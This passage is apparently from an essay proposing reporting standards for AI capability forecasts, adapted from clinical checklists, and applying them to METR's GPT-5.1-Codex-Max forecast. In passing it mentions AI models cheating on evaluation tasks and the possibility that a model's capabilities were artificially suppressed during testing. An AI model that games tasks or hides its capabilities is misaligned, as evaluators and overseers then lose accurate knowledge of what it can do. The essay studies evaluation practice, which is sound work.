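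Collins and colleagues warn that the checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool", since an author can describe a bad study completely. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging quality. It has 16 questions on how researchers built a formula and 18 on how they tested it, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The two sets are separate because researchers can test a badly built formula fairly and find that it is inaccurate, while a flawed test can make even a good formula look better than it is. Assessors also judge whether a study suits their own purpose, since a sound formula for hospital patients may be of no use to a family doctor.

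Several of these questions apply equally well to capability forecasts. Assessors check whether the predictors would have been available when someone needed the prediction. A backtest fails this check if it uses benchmark scores that evaluators revised later. Assessors also check whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors. METR's staff decide by hand whether an AI model cheated on a task, and knowing the trend's prediction could unintentionally influence them. Almost every capability forecast would have trouble with the question about sample size.

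### What the standards for AI evaluations cover

*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that TRIPOD+AI and related medical guidelines do not cover tests of an off-the-shelf AI model's capabilities, and proposes VERSIO-AI, a guideline for such tests. Two other standards, STREAM and AEF-1, are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. METR staff contributed to both, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

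McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this checklist, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They should also describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and number of runs, and compare the AI model's performance with people's where possible. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend the checklist to areas such as cybersecurity.

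STREAM covers forecasts only briefly. Under STREAM, developers should include predictions about near-term performance, and state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered these conditions in advance. But the checklist has no item on the data or method behind a prediction, so a developer could perhaps satisfy the part on predictions by writing that it expects the next AI model to score about 10 points higher.

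AEF-1 is a standard for the independence of outside evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, and Transluce's *Governance* dates it to December 4, 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write AEF-1, says it follows the standard by requesting versions of AI models without safety training, accepting no funding that depends on its findings, and keeping control of its methods and conclusions. It also discloses which versions it tested and any conflicts of interest. These practices would make an outside forecast more credible, but SecureBio's account contains nothing specific to forecasts, such as how to choose a reference class or calculate a prediction interval.

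### A reporting list for capability forecasts

The list below adapts these rules to forecasts of an AI model's capabilities. It is a proposal with no official standing.

| Item | What the forecaster should state | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| AI model and date | Which AI models the forecast covers, whether unreleased ones count, and for what date | TRIPOD+AI: target population |
| Outcome and test version | The measure, the exact set of tasks, and how to score cheating and faulty tasks | TRIPOD+AI: definition of the outcome |
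| Elicitation | The tools, computing budget and number of attempts assumed | STREAM: elicitation |
| Reference class | Which earlier AI models are in the fit, and which are left out and why | TRIPOD+AI: eligibility and omitted data |
| Specifications | Every curve and set of predictors tried, with its result | TRIPOD+AI: steps in building the formula |
| Prediction interval | A central forecast and a range for one new AI model, with the sources of uncertainty included | STREAM: measures of uncertainty |
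| Conditions | Events that would make the forecast void, defined so that outsiders can recognise them | STREAM: what would prove a conclusion wrong |
| Past record | Results of earlier forecasts by the same method, including misses | TRIPOD+AI: accuracy |
| Cut-off | The level and probability at which the decision would change | STREAM: results that rule a capability in or out |
| Unverified information | Who supplied it, who checked it, and who could change the text | TRIPOD+AI: funding and conflicts; AEF-1: independence |
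| Scoring | When, how and by whom the forecast will be compared with the result | TRIPOD+AI: protocol and registration |

A published capability forecast should describe its scoring rule in more detail than is needed in medicine. A clinical prediction model makes thousands of predictions, and researchers judge it by its accuracy across all of them. A capability forecast may have only one outcome, so a change in the scoring rule can turn a hit into a miss. Forecasters could borrow from *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol under which evaluators register their plan before a test, then document and justify any departure from it.

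The cut-off connects the forecast to a decision. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators explain why they developed an evaluation and in which contexts its results apply. For a forecast, this means naming the decision it should inform.

### METR's forecast, item by item

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a useful case because METR explains its assumptions at length. METR set an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and a more conservative limit of 20 hours. The report came out about two weeks before AEF-1.

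| Item | Stated | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI model and date | AI models that OpenAI develops in the next six months; the bound is for April 2026 | Whether "develops" means finishing training, using internally or releasing |
| Outcome and test version | 50% time horizon on 170 tasks from three named suites, with clear cheating scored as failure | What to do if the tasks change |
| Elicitation | METR's own scaffold, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt | The tools and budget assumed for future AI models |
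| Reference class | OpenAI's AI models "over the past years" | A written list of them, and the reason for using only one company |
| Specifications | One calculation, and a belief about what most others would give | The other calculations and their results |
| Prediction interval | An upper limit, at the 97.5th percentile | A central forecast, a lower limit, and the scatter of new AI models around the trend |
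| Conditions | No exceptional breakthrough in algorithms or particularly large increase in compute | How large either would have to be |
| Past record | METR had made such projections for only about eight months | A score for the earlier ones, or a backtest |
| Cut-off | 20 hours is too low for the two dangers METR considered | What would be high enough, and what METR would then recommend |
| Unverified information | A table of OpenAI's statements, which METR says it did not verify | The confidential information behind the 20-hour figure |
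| Scoring | Nothing | A date, a rule and someone responsible |

METR is best at disclosing the unverified information it relied on. It groups OpenAI's statements under five assumptions, so readers can see which part of the argument would fail if a statement were false. For example, OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the AI model's relevant capabilities, and METR relied on this when it judged that its results were not misleading. METR also published a timeline, which shows how little time it had. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and said that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

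The missing scatter affects the bound. METR's calculation varies OpenAI's growth rate and the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR describes no step that allows for a new AI model landing above or below the trend. The possible effect can be roughly calculated. If the central forecast was 7 hours, between the results for doubling times of seven months and four months, a bound of 13 hours 25 minutes implies a standard error of 0.33 in natural logarithms. Adding a scatter of 0.3, as in the earlier example with nine AI models, raises the standard error to √(0.33² + 0.3²), or 0.45, and the bound to about 17 hours. That is still below 20 hours, but leaves much less room for other errors.

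METR uses examples to explain what a 20-hour time horizon means. An AI model at that level would still fail about half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR adds that AI models usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. But it never says what time horizon would be too high, so if a later bound were 30 hours, readers would not know whether METR's conclusion should change. The percentile also matters, because even a correct 97.5th percentile leaves a 2.5% chance of a higher result, which is too much for a developer whose cut-off is 1%.

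METR could have added a short rule for scoring the forecast: on May 1, 2026, compare the bound with the longest time horizon METR has measured for any OpenAI model on the same 170 tasks, counting cheating as failure. It would also have needed to say how to score the forecast if the interval around the measurement included the bound. METR specified neither, so when it changed its task suite two months later, the forecast and the results were on different scales.

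### Secret data and developers' approval

Some of the information on the list is confidential. Outsiders cannot repeat a forecast based on unpublished compute figures, for example. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing sensitive test details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from it. A developer that relies on secret figures could do the same, and the third party could rerun the fit and confirm the interval.

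Confidential information can change the result a lot. If OpenAI had had an equally capable model 120 days before the release, rather than the 60 METR assumed, the bound would have risen to about 19 hours with a four-month doubling time, or 21 hours with a three-month one. Readers have to trust that OpenAI's confidential information supports the 20-hour figure.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's text. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

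A developer's right to block publication can also distort a forecaster's record. Suppose an evaluator makes ten forecasts, four of them alarming, and developers block two of the alarming ones. The public then sees eight forecasts, 25% of them alarming, when the true share is 40%. If the evaluator registered every forecast with an outside body before showing it to the developer, the public would at least know how many were missing.

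SecureBio lets developers flag confidential business information in its reports but not remove unfavourable findings, and it says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 signatories asked AI companies to give full editorial control to outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

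### When a complete checklist hides a weak forecast

A forecaster could truthfully complete every item on the list and still publish a nearly worthless forecast, such as one based on three AI models, one curve and no past record. Someone still has to judge whether the reference class is suitable and the interval wide enough, as assessors do with PROBAST+AI. McCaslin and colleagues likewise say that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying tests. Scoring a forecast by its number of completed items would make the problem worse, because a missing prediction interval would count the same as a missing version number.

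Rules on independence can also create false confidence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass the check while hoping to work for the company they are evaluating. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot address evaluators' fear of losing access to future AI models if their findings are unwelcome. Disclosing who supplied information, as METR did, does not remove that fear.

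### Did the clinical rules improve practice?

There is little evidence that they did. The first TRIPOD checklist appeared in 2015 and the first version of PROBAST in 2019, both before researchers published the Covid-19 formulas. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a review of cancer studies, found that reporting still needed to improve. Moons and colleagues say that reviews of AI-based clinical prediction models have consistently found most studies poorly reported and conducted.

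Incomplete reporting can prevent assessors from using the newer tools. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of formulas that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older PROBAST instead of a full PROBAST+AI assessment. Many of the reviewed studies predated the newer tool and lacked the details it requires, so its ratings would mostly have reflected missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

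Despite these findings, the rules may have helped, because reporting might have been worse without them. Finding out would require comparing similar studies from before and after a rule, or from journals that do and do not enforce it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, provides a scoring tool that should make such comparisons easier. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) provides a baseline for STREAM by comparing its checklist with three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, before STREAM came out. Researchers could score later reports in the same way.

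The Covid-19 record shows that researchers will not follow a checklist just because it exists. Moons and colleagues propose that journals and funders recommend or require their quality criteria, and that regulators use them when they review medical software. Capability forecasts usually appear on the websites of companies, evaluators and individual bloggers, where no editor can send back an incomplete one. Regulators are better placed to require complete forecasts. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to explain the assumptions behind their forecasts, and the EU could also ask them for the reference class, the past record and a scoring rule.
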